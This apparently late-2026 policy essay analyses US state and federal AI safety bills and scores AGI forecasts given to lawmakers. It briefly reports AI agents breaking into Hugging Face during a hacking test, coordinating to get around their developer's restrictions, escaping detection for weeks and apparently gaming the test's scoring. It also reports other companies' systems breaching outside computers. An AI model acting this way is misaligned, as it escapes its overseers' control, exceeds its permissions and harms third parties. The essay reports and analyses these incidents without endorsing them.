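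Fiefia told the committee that the bill required no government approval and did not touch development, and that he had removed a mandatory outside audit. TechNet still objected that the bill went well beyond California's and New York's laws, and that child safety and frontier model safety were separate problems that did not belong in one framework. The second objection had some merit, since a chatbot far less capable than a frontier model can still harm a child. Fiefia had limited the problem by writing separate plans for the two risks. The committee approved the bill unanimously on January 27.

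White House officials then spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and offered no changes that would make it acceptable. The White House followed on February 12 with a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's "AI Agenda" without naming a provision, a legal problem or a cost. The White House objected to the whole bill, including the child protection plan, although the president's order had said it would leave child safety to the states.

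*As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that Mike Schultz, the Republican speaker of the Utah House, said he could understand federal concerns about a state telling Washington what to do on national security. The bill's duties fell on companies, however, and its definition of catastrophic risk excluded lawful federal activity. Cabrera also reports that Republican leaders worried that rules on development could drive companies abroad. ParentsRISE!, a group that campaigns for online safety, wrote to the state's leaders that the risks "are not hypothetical". Mintz (2026) quotes a joint letter in which Republican state lawmakers protested against the pressure on Utah and other states.

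HB 286 never reached a final vote. The Better Utah Institute's bill history shows that it never left the House, although Broadband Breakfast reported that it died in the state Senate. Legislators put it on hold on February 5 and struck its enacting clause on March 6, according to PRIA (2026). The hold came a week before the memo, so the memo cannot have caused it, although the private talks may have. The bill might also have failed without the White House's involvement. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* reports that a separate bill on companion chatbots passed the House 68 to 1 and then fell three votes short in the Senate.

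Fiefia suffered no obvious political penalty. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast. The win may reassure other Republicans considering sponsoring an AI bill, though it does not show that voters backed his.

### Illinois adds outside audits

Democratic-led states kept passing AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and on July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Like Newsom, Pritzker justified the law by pointing to federal inaction. He said Congress and the president should have been passing similar laws but that many of them were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported.

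Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's and New York's laws. SB 315 also adds whistleblower duties and prevents Illinois cities from making their own AI rules, even though the state was resisting federal preemption.

The most important addition is a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party, which developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire. Latham & Watkins (2026) find no such requirement in California's or New York's law. Legislators in both states had removed audit requirements from their bills, as Fiefia had in Utah. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can sue.

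An auditor can catch violations of a company's published safety plan that a regulator reading the company's own summaries might miss. But an audit does not let the auditor stop a release, and a company could pass while following a weak plan. Most of SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement on January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This timing is better than in the version California dropped, which would have required audits from 2030. Illinois's audits would begin about a year after Anthropic expected powerful AI, but before the latest date that fits Altman's forecast of AGI.

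The Illinois law also weakens the complaint about a patchwork, at least for frontier safety. Dougherty (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that the three states made up about 40% of the American AI market, and Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls their laws "essentially a national framework". Companies still face different deadlines and regulators, but they can build one compliance programme and add the Illinois audit. The complaint is stronger for laws on hiring, housing and other uses of AI, where states have not adopted a common model.

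## Federal bills and calls to slow development, 2026

In 2025 Congress argued over blocking state AI laws but did not agree on a federal law to replace them. In 2026 members drafted several federal bills, and the main argument for legislation changed. Supporters had mostly predicted AGI or a dangerous capability. By September they were also saying that AI had begun to help build its successors and that some systems had already escaped their developers' control.

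### From forecasts to reports

Altman told the Senate in May 2025 that AI tools would start helping to create the next ones. Amodei wrote in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI.

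Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much of their AI research AI already does. Anthropic reported in September that Claude, its AI model, "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. But people still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, Help Net Security reported.

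These figures are decent evidence that AI now does much of the labour of AI research, but poor evidence that it could do the research alone. Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26% is the most striking, but it covers six months and the company graded itself.

Several incidents suggested that AI companies could lose control of their systems. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's office, says that more than 1,000 agents found a way onto the internet, sent one another tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to get around OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged that their systems broke into other companies' computers.

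METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. That makes the attack look more like cheating on a very large scale than a rebellion. It shows that a leading company could lose track of its own models for days, which is what incident-reporting laws are about, but it doesn't show that AGI is near.

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, collects the sponsors' statements from July 23, including Houchin's remark about the escaped AI system. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire". Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said "the window to get AI policy right is closing". None of the six sponsors mentioned AGI or gave a year.

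### The three-year bargain

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. The draft offered safety advocates binding federal rules and the industry relief from state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) called it the Republicans' most viable route to federal AI rules before the midterm elections.

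Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, much as under California's SB 53. Violations could have cost them up to $1 million a day, according to Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The main addition was an audit every six months by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. Auditors would have judged whether a company's framework was good enough and whether the company was following it, which goes further than Illinois's compliance audit.

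In exchange, no state could have "establish[ed], continue[d] in effect, or enforce[d]" a law specifically regulating the development of any AI model, according to *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. States would have kept their general laws, their common law (rules established by judges' decisions), and their power to regulate the use of models. State attorneys general could also have requested the federal reports and sued under the federal rules.

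The freeze would also have covered laws that don't address catastrophic risk. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have preempted the three states' frontier laws, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks.

The freeze and the federal safety duties and audits would all have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. The table shows the timeline for those three years if the draft had become law on July 1, 2027.

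| Date | What would have happened |
|---|---|
| July 2027 | States can no longer enforce laws on model development |
| January 2028 | The Commerce Department's AI centre first reports to Congress on incidents and on gaps in its powers; Illinois's own audit rule would have taken effect |
| July 2028 | Deadline for developers to hire their first federal auditors; about when Kokotajlo expects an automated coder |
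| October 2028 to October 2029 | Hassabis's range for AGI |
| July 2030 | The freeze, the federal duties and the audits all lapse |

The three-year freeze on state powers would have been a fairly small concession for someone who expects AGI around 2050, because states would have regained those powers two decades before they mattered most. If Hassabis is right, the freeze would have covered the whole period in which AGI arrived, and a state that thought the federal rules too weak could not have strengthened them in time.

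But a short timeline also makes the federal rules in the bargain more valuable. California and New York require no outside audits, and having an auditor who can question a company's safety plan in 2028 may matter more than a state's freedom to pass a better law in 2029. People who expect AGI soon should care most about the quality of the federal rules and how soon they take effect. The draft was disappointing on timing, since it would have given developers a year to hire an auditor.

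The sunset has a similar problem. If AGI arrived in 2029, the audits would lapse a year later, about when they were most needed, unless Congress acted. The sunset does keep states from losing power permanently, and it forces Congress to revisit a fast-changing subject.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor set by states into "a federal ceiling". His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but didn't think it offered enough to justify displacing state law. On the right, Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing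 the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The draft would also have funded better forecasts. The National Science Foundation would have run a prize competition every six months for accurate short-range predictions, such as how well models would do on benchmarks. The Labor Department would have published employment forecasts two, four and eight years ahead for occupations that AI might affect, and kept a public record of their accuracy. Congress had mostly relied on timelines from people with a stake in the answer, so a record of scored forecasts would have been an improvement, even if it didn't cover AGI.

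### The FRONTIER Act and the power to stop a model

Seven weeks later the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act. Its preemption of state law would be narrower, covering only transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, but it would be permanent because the bill dropped the three-year limit.

The preemption clause in the U.S. House text of the bill would bar states from requiring companies to disclose their tests for catastrophic risk or obtain approval before releasing a model. It does not as clearly bar states from forbidding the release of models that are too dangerous, as New York's legislature voted to do in June 2025. Read literally, the clause would override the milder rules states had passed but might still let them enact the stricter one that governors had rejected. Companies would no doubt argue in court that the federal law preempted that rule too.

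Large developers would have a year to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor, but the clause overriding state law has no such delay. A company could spend most of that year free of California's duty to follow a published framework before the federal duty began. If AI is improving as fast as the sponsors said, Congress should have made both provisions start together.

The bill's most important addition was a power to stop a model. The June draft relied on fines and on court orders to make developers comply. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure would have several steps:

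1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, after giving the company a chance to respond and fix the problem unless the danger is too close for that. The order lasts up to 45 days.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. A decision follows within 30 days of the request.
3. The Secretary may then issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.
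4. The company can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

Violating an order could bring penalties of $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison. No other American frontier safety law gives an official this power. To use it, the Secretary has to find that a particular model is dangerous now or about to be, which does not require a forecast of AGI.

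The very largest developers would have to retain a licensed assessor, who would alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. The developer would choose the assessor. An assessor that missed a danger could lose its licence, but it could be sued over the resulting catastrophe only for wilful misconduct that killed or seriously injured someone.

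The assessors' standard is questionable too. They would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A company that believed its model would cure diseases and transform the economy could claim benefits large enough to justify almost any risk, and the people bearing that risk might not benefit.

The bill improves on SB 53's incident reporting because it would require developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. The July break-in would probably have qualified. The bill left out the June draft's whistleblower protections, although states could probably have kept their own.

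### A pause until there is a regulator

On August 10, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg asking them to "stand by your words" and pause AI development, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). On September 3, the day OpenAI released its Astra model, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

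The proposal would permanently ban superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would then monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. People who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. Because the definition includes AI that only matches human performance, the bill would ban AGI as most people use the term, and OpenAI could not lawfully build what it exists to build, according to its charter. The phrase "a broad range" is also loose enough that a prosecutor might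 try to apply the ban to models already on sale. The definition would have to be tighter before a court could use it.

If the shortest timelines are right, the pause is the only one of the federal proposals that would directly provide more time. The others would give officials better information, and the FRONTIER Act would also let them stop individual models. But the pause would have no fixed length. The FRONTIER Act gives an existing department 180 days to write its main rules, and a new agency would probably need longer than that, even after Congress had created and funded it. An administration that disliked the rules could prolong the pause by not writing them, though it seems more likely that an administration opposed to the pause would quickly approve weak rules.

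Sanders based his case partly on the companies' own promises. His office noted that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause development if their technology outran their safeguards, and claimed none had taken "meaningful steps" to do so. That claim was too harsh on OpenAI, whose *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some of its training that August. Still, Common Dreams reported that Altman said that week, "we have needed more time to catch up" on safety and security.

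Company leaders had attached conditions to their support for slowing down. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a release from Bernie Sanders's office about an earlier bill, reports that Hassabis would back a pause if he knew other countries and companies would pause too. Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries also slowed down. A federal law would make every American company stop at once, so none would lose ground to another, but it could not make other countries stop. Sanders and Casar would have the United States seek international agreements and use export controls, but the pause would start before anyone knew whether China would join. If the American lead is a few months, as senators guessed in 2025, a year's pause could use it up.

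The same day, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a much milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. Under it, a federal standards agency would publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked to the press. The leak was awkward because Amodei had published an essay only weeks before calling for pacing frontier development, and the draft contained nothing on pace. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the essay's ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy. He said the draft translated proposals Anthropic had been making for months and left out some of what the company wanted. The blogger thezvi reprinted much of Cimino's reply and argued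 with it point by point.

Cimino said that Congress should preempt state safety law only in exchange for "a very strong federal standard", and only narrowly. He thought uniform federal rules made sense for publishing test results and reporting incidents. States would keep their laws on children and whistleblowers, and their common law on liability. He promised to make clearer that they could also regulate independent evaluators and a developer's ability to shut a model down. He defended some preemption by saying that certain members of Congress would not vote for a bill without it.

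thezvi replied that the draft bill was not a very strong standard. He asked why anyone should accept the old compromise in October, when the case for acting had grown and Democrats seemed likely to win the House and probably the Senate. He also objected that a company shows what it will settle for when it circulates a bill. The election soon proved that his argument about timing was a good one.

Cimino and thezvi disagreed most sharply about blocking a model. Anthropic wanted the Commerce Department to ask a federal court to do it, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. Critics said the draft set the burden of proof too high. Cimino answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so courts should apply a real standard, but not one so high that the power is never used. He compared blocking a model to urgent cases in workplace and chemical safety. thezvi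 thought the comparison was badly wrong because a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. He wanted the government to take the model down first and argue afterwards. In his view, the government already does this in practice, as with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies.

The FRONTIER Act is closer to his position, since the Secretary could act alone and the company could challenge the merits in court only after a final order. The company could go weeks without ordinary judicial review, which gives an administration a worrying amount of power over a company that has displeased it. A judge can issue an emergency order within a day or so if the evidence is ready. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach, so faster detection would have helped far more than acting without a judge. The argument for acting first is stronger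 when officials already know of a danger but cannot yet prove it.

thezvi also complained that the draft kept California's thresholds for casualties and damage, under which the Hugging Face attack "would not trigger anything". If Cimino described the draft correctly, that goes too far, because developers would have had to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems. The thresholds would still have limited the rest of the bill. He welcomed the power to halt a model's internal use, which he thought would have been a non-starter before the July attack, although the FRONTIER Act had already included one.

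Cimino said that Anthropic would work on stricter incident reporting and on ways to stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators. In the coming months it would also explore how the government could adjust the pace of the whole industry.

### The White House accord

The administration preferred voluntary measures. In early June, days before the Obernolte–Trahan draft, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Broadband Breakfast described the order as a retreat from stricter oversight. On September 29 he and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

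Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. Its measures somewhat resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, without the penalties, licensed assessors or emergency orders. It could still help if the auditors are independent and publish what they find. But a company that expected its rivals to cheat would have the same reason to cut corners as before, and Anthropic's and Bores's best argument for a law had been that it would relieve that pressure.

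Trump opposed slowing AI development, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowing never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The accord's title suggests he accepted that AI was becoming extraordinarily powerful, but he reached the opposite conclusion to Sanders.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll asked about AI and data centres together, so some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills.

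The outgoing Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. The House sent it to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it in January 2027, and Trahan may do that without Obernolte. Her rewrite would displace only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting, and require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit it to audits.

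Floor preemption would change the bargain behind the June draft. A state that distrusts the federal rules could pass stricter ones at any time, so it would not have to guess whether AGI will arrive during a freeze. The industry would lose the single national standard that made the bargain attractive, and a Republican sponsor would have less reason to sign on.

The rules on recursive self-improvement would put the newest version of the short-timeline claim into a bill. They would help officials only if companies measured the same thing. Anthropic's 26% is the share of work that its own model classified as led by Claude, and another company could choose a definition that gave 5% or 60%. A common measure would let Congress see whether the share was rising across the industry. Disclosure alone would not slow development, but if Trahan keeps the original bill's emergency orders, it would give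 the Secretary better grounds for using them.

Despite winning the elections, Democrats cannot do this alone. They will be four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a Trump veto. Republicans can therefore still demand broader preemption in exchange for their support, as Cimino had warned.

Democrats had not settled who would write an AI bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, had declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdiction. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on December 1 over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who had backed a joint committee on AI. More than two dozen House members from both parties had formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans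 to help write bills and to tell Congress quickly what went wrong when an AI system malfunctions.

States may well move first. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats now hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more state governments. Eight states are suing OpenAI, and thezvi reports that they want a court to forbid the company from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it can ensure that the models will share human values. Nobody can currently promise that, so such an order would in effect ban OpenAI from that work indefinitely. If the suit rests on general state law, neither the June draft nor the original FRONTIER Act would have clearly stopped it.

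## How the dates given to lawmakers have fared

By December 2026, some of the dates given to lawmakers since 2023 had passed, and others were close. Most of the speakers hedged so much that nobody can judge their predictions right or wrong. The hedges also changed with the setting. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, warned of a substantial biological risk "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He left out that condition when he spoke, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record.

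Policymakers heard at least three versions of Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" in 2025, some stronger than others. In March Anthropic told the White House that it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In June Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, told a House committee that it "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027", which leaves open whether anyone would build it. Testimony for another House panel, published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, quoted Amodei as saying that AI smarter than almost all humans was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, had only called AGI "plausible" within three years.

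The table lists eight claims. Seven went to lawmakers or governments, and the last came from a White House adviser.

| Speaker and date | Forum | Claim, with its hedge | Falls due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | Senate subcommittee | "Substantial risk" that AI could supply all the missing knowledge for a biological attack, without guardrails | July 2025 to July 2026 | Due; models know much more, but large practical help to novices is unproven |
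| Bengio, July 2023 | Senate subcommittee | Human-level AI "within a few years or decades" | No clear end | Cannot fail for decades |
| Saunders, September 2024 | Senate subcommittee | AGI "plausible" in "as little as three years" | September 2027 at the earliest | Open, and hard to refute even then |
| Amodei, August 2024 | Letter to Newsom | Serious misuse possible "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years" | August 2025 to August 2027 | Well supported for hacking, not for biology |
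| Anthropic, March 2025 | Submission to the White House | Powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Late 2026 to the end of 2027 | Window just open; not here on the evidence so far |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Submission to the White House | Training one frontier model will take about five gigawatts of power by 2027 | 2027 | Open, but easy to check |
| Altman, May 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee | "Confident" of AGI during Trump's term | January 2029 | Depends on the definition |
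| Krishnan, August 2025 | Post on X | Imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong" | At once | Premature |

### Biological weapons

Amodei's 2023 forecast is the only one in the table whose full time range has passed. He based it on growth in three inputs. By his figures, the number of chips used to train a model was growing by a factor of two to five each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient every year. Multiplying these rates gives growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year in the inputs to training, but that doesn't measure a model's knowledge of biology.

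He was right that models would learn more biology. Clark reported that the model Anthropic released in February 2025 scored about 50 out of 100 on a set of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, and that Claude Sonnet 4, released in May, scored over 80.

The developers' own risk classifications rose too. Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 as a precaution two months before Amodei's window opened. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology, also as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic went further in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, writing that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological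 weapons. Well-resourced attackers are a smaller group than the "many more actors" Amodei had warned the Senate about.

The best evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks modelled on producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the other relied on the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range was 0.74 to 2.62, so they could not rule out that AI slightly reduced the chance of success.

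So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It is stronger evidence against a large benefit, because if AI had supplied all the missing pieces, far more than one in twenty of its users should have succeeded. The developers' classifications are consistent with this, because a company that cannot rule out a danger has good reason to add safeguards, even if a later trial finds little effect.

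But the trial ran from June to August 2025, at the very start of the period Amodei's forecast covered, and nobody appears to have published a comparable one with 2026 models. His forecast had therefore probably not come true by mid-2025, and whether it had by mid-2026 remains unsettled. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that biological risks "may soon follow" those from hacking, which suggests he did not think his forecast had already come true.

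The condition about guardrails makes the forecast even harder to score. Leading American developers did add safeguards, so the absence of an attack does not refute the forecast. Other developers did much less. According to Clark, DeepSeek's updated R1 refused to answer four of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude 4 models refused 12 and 13.

Amodei did better with his 2024 letter to Newsom, because the "serious misuse" it forecast included cyberattacks. In June 2026 he wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had shown "very real risks" to cybersecurity. He was judging his own forecast by his own company's model, but there is outside evidence too. In July 2026, less than two years after the letter, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in showed that AI systems could penetrate a real company, though it was not misuse, because no person had directed it.

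### Powerful AI by late 2026 or 2027

Anthropic defined powerful AI as AI that would match Nobel Prize winners and work alone for hours, days or weeks, like "a highly capable employee".

METR gauges that kind of independent work by estimating how long tasks would take a skilled person and finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's newest model when the company wrote to the White House. For Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it was at least 16 hours, or two working days. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring beyond that length. The trend strongly supports Anthropic's expectation of longer independent work.

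However, an employee who fails half the time is not highly capable. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts GPT-6 Astra's working time from 12 hours to 70 minutes, though METR's estimate for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, was also about 12 hours.

Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar environments. The second score depended heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize, which runs the test, recorded 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI. The lower score is better for comparing models, and even that was far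 beyond existing models when the test appeared in March.

Success on such problems has not reliably carried over to ordinary work. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a November post by the blogger Zvi, said that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved extremely hard problems but had great trouble working out what its user wanted. Huxiu describes an AI system that ran a San Francisco shop, fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave uncritically and lost $62,000 in four months. One badly run shop proves little about AI in general, and a Nobel laureate might have done no better. But a capable employee needs this kind of judgement, and Anthropic's definition requires it.

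Anthropic's leaders did not claim that powerful AI had arrived on schedule. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that it was likely if AI kept improving with computing power for "only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. The early end of that range falls within the window Anthropic gave the White House, but the late end is six months past it. In October Clark said that "the singularity is here", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). He was arguing that AI had begun to speed up scientific discovery, a weaker claim than saying it matched Nobel Prize winners. Zvi wrote in *AI #195* on November 19 that AI capable of all remote work might or might not arrive within a year.

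### Whether AGI has already arrived

Altman gave the Senate a firmer forecast than Saunders did, but people can judge it only once they agree on what AGI is. Huxiu traces the term's popularity to a book title. Around 2001, a group of researchers wanted a name for machines with general abilities, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The name described their goal but didn't specify how to test whether a machine had reached it.

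When OpenAI launched Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era. According to Huxiu, when one asked whether he was formally announcing AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission or a spiritual concept. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said more directly that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia would sell more chips if customers believed him. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that Australian specialists disputed OpenAI's description. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, prefers the term "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman at some things and unreliable at others.

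The table applies four definitions to Altman's forecast that AGI would arrive before January 2029.

| Definition of AGI | Had it arrived by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| "Emerging AGI", the lowest of DeepMind's five levels | Yes, and before Altman spoke, since ChatGPT qualified in 2023 |
| Altman's to the Senate: human-level work on increasingly complex problems in many fields | Arguably |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown; systems still need frequent help with longer tasks |
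| The Forecasting Research Institute's: outdoes top-tenth professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at limited cost | No |

Depending on how AGI is defined, Altman's prediction was already true before he made it, is arguably true now, or has two more years to come true. People who use different definitions can keep disagreeing whatever the systems do. This makes Huxiu unconvincing when it argues that AGI is not here because its arrival would have ended the dispute.

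The unclear meaning of "AGI" also causes practical problems. OpenAI's contract once had terms that depended on AGI arriving, and Huxiu reports that a fixed period has replaced them. If two companies with a great deal of money at stake prefer a fixed period, a legislature would be unwise to make a legal duty start when AGI arrives.

### The announcement that imminent AGI was disproved

When Krishnan declared imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong" in August 2025, none of the AGI dates in the table had arrived, and Anthropic's window was still more than a year away.

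Sacks had called AGI overhyped the same week, and Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* responded by pointing to METR's graph of the length of tasks AI models can complete. METR's estimate for GPT-5 was about three and a half hours, more than three times its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six months earlier. Users were disappointed partly because the name GPT-5 suggested a bigger improvement than OpenAI had made.

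Sacks made a more careful claim than Krishnan, and it has held up better. He observed that the leading models were close together, and wrote that there was "no guarantee that this continues", according to the copy on Marginal Revolution. Fifteen months later they were still close. Zvi reported that the top models all scored 62 on one widely used index when Anthropic's ran at a reasonable setting. So no company has pulled far ahead, although all have advanced quickly.

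### Scoring a "could"

A witness who says AGI "could" arrive by some date claims only that this is possible, and one who says "as soon as" gives an earliest date but no latest one. If September 2027 passes without AGI, Saunders can fairly say that he only called that date plausible.

Saunders gave a probability of at least 10% that something "catastrophically dangerous" would exist within about three years, which makes his claim easier to score. Forecasters often grade such figures with a Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If his figure is taken as exactly 10%, Saunders would score 0.01 if no such system appeared and 0.81 if one did. Someone who had called it impossible would score 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Their scores are almost equal if nothing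 happens, so one forecast is a poor way to tell a sensible warning from a needless one. If a witness made a hundred well-calibrated forecasts at 10%, about ten should come true, but lawmakers rarely have more than a few from any witness, and somebody would still have to decide what counts as catastrophically dangerous.

The claim about electricity is the easiest in the table to check. If developers disclose the power they use, anyone can compare it with Anthropic's figure of five gigawatts at the end of 2027. But legislators will learn little about danger from that comparison. Claims about a named capability, such as helping a novice through laboratory work, are a better compromise. They are harder to check than electricity use, but researchers can test them in a trial, and the result bears directly on what a law should do.

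Where company leaders' forecasts can be judged, they have tended to be too early. Amodei's biological forecast probably was, and his date for powerful AI has moved later. In March 2025 he also said publicly that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That did not happen, though by June 2026 he was saying that AI wrote most of the code at major AI companies. Hassabis lengthened his estimate for AGI and then shortened it. CSET quoted him in 2025 as putting AGI three to five years away; he said five to ten years that December, and two to three in October 2026.

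Sceptics have tended to err in the other direction. Krishnan announced a result before it was known, and Marcus cut his offhand estimate of 50 years to between 8 and 15 years in little more than two years. Neither of Marcus's dates has come, so he has not yet been shown wrong, but his revision is much larger than Amodei's. The pattern also fits Todd's review of recent predictions. However, these are only a handful of forecasts, and several come from the same company.

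## The charge that companies predict AGI and oppose rules for it

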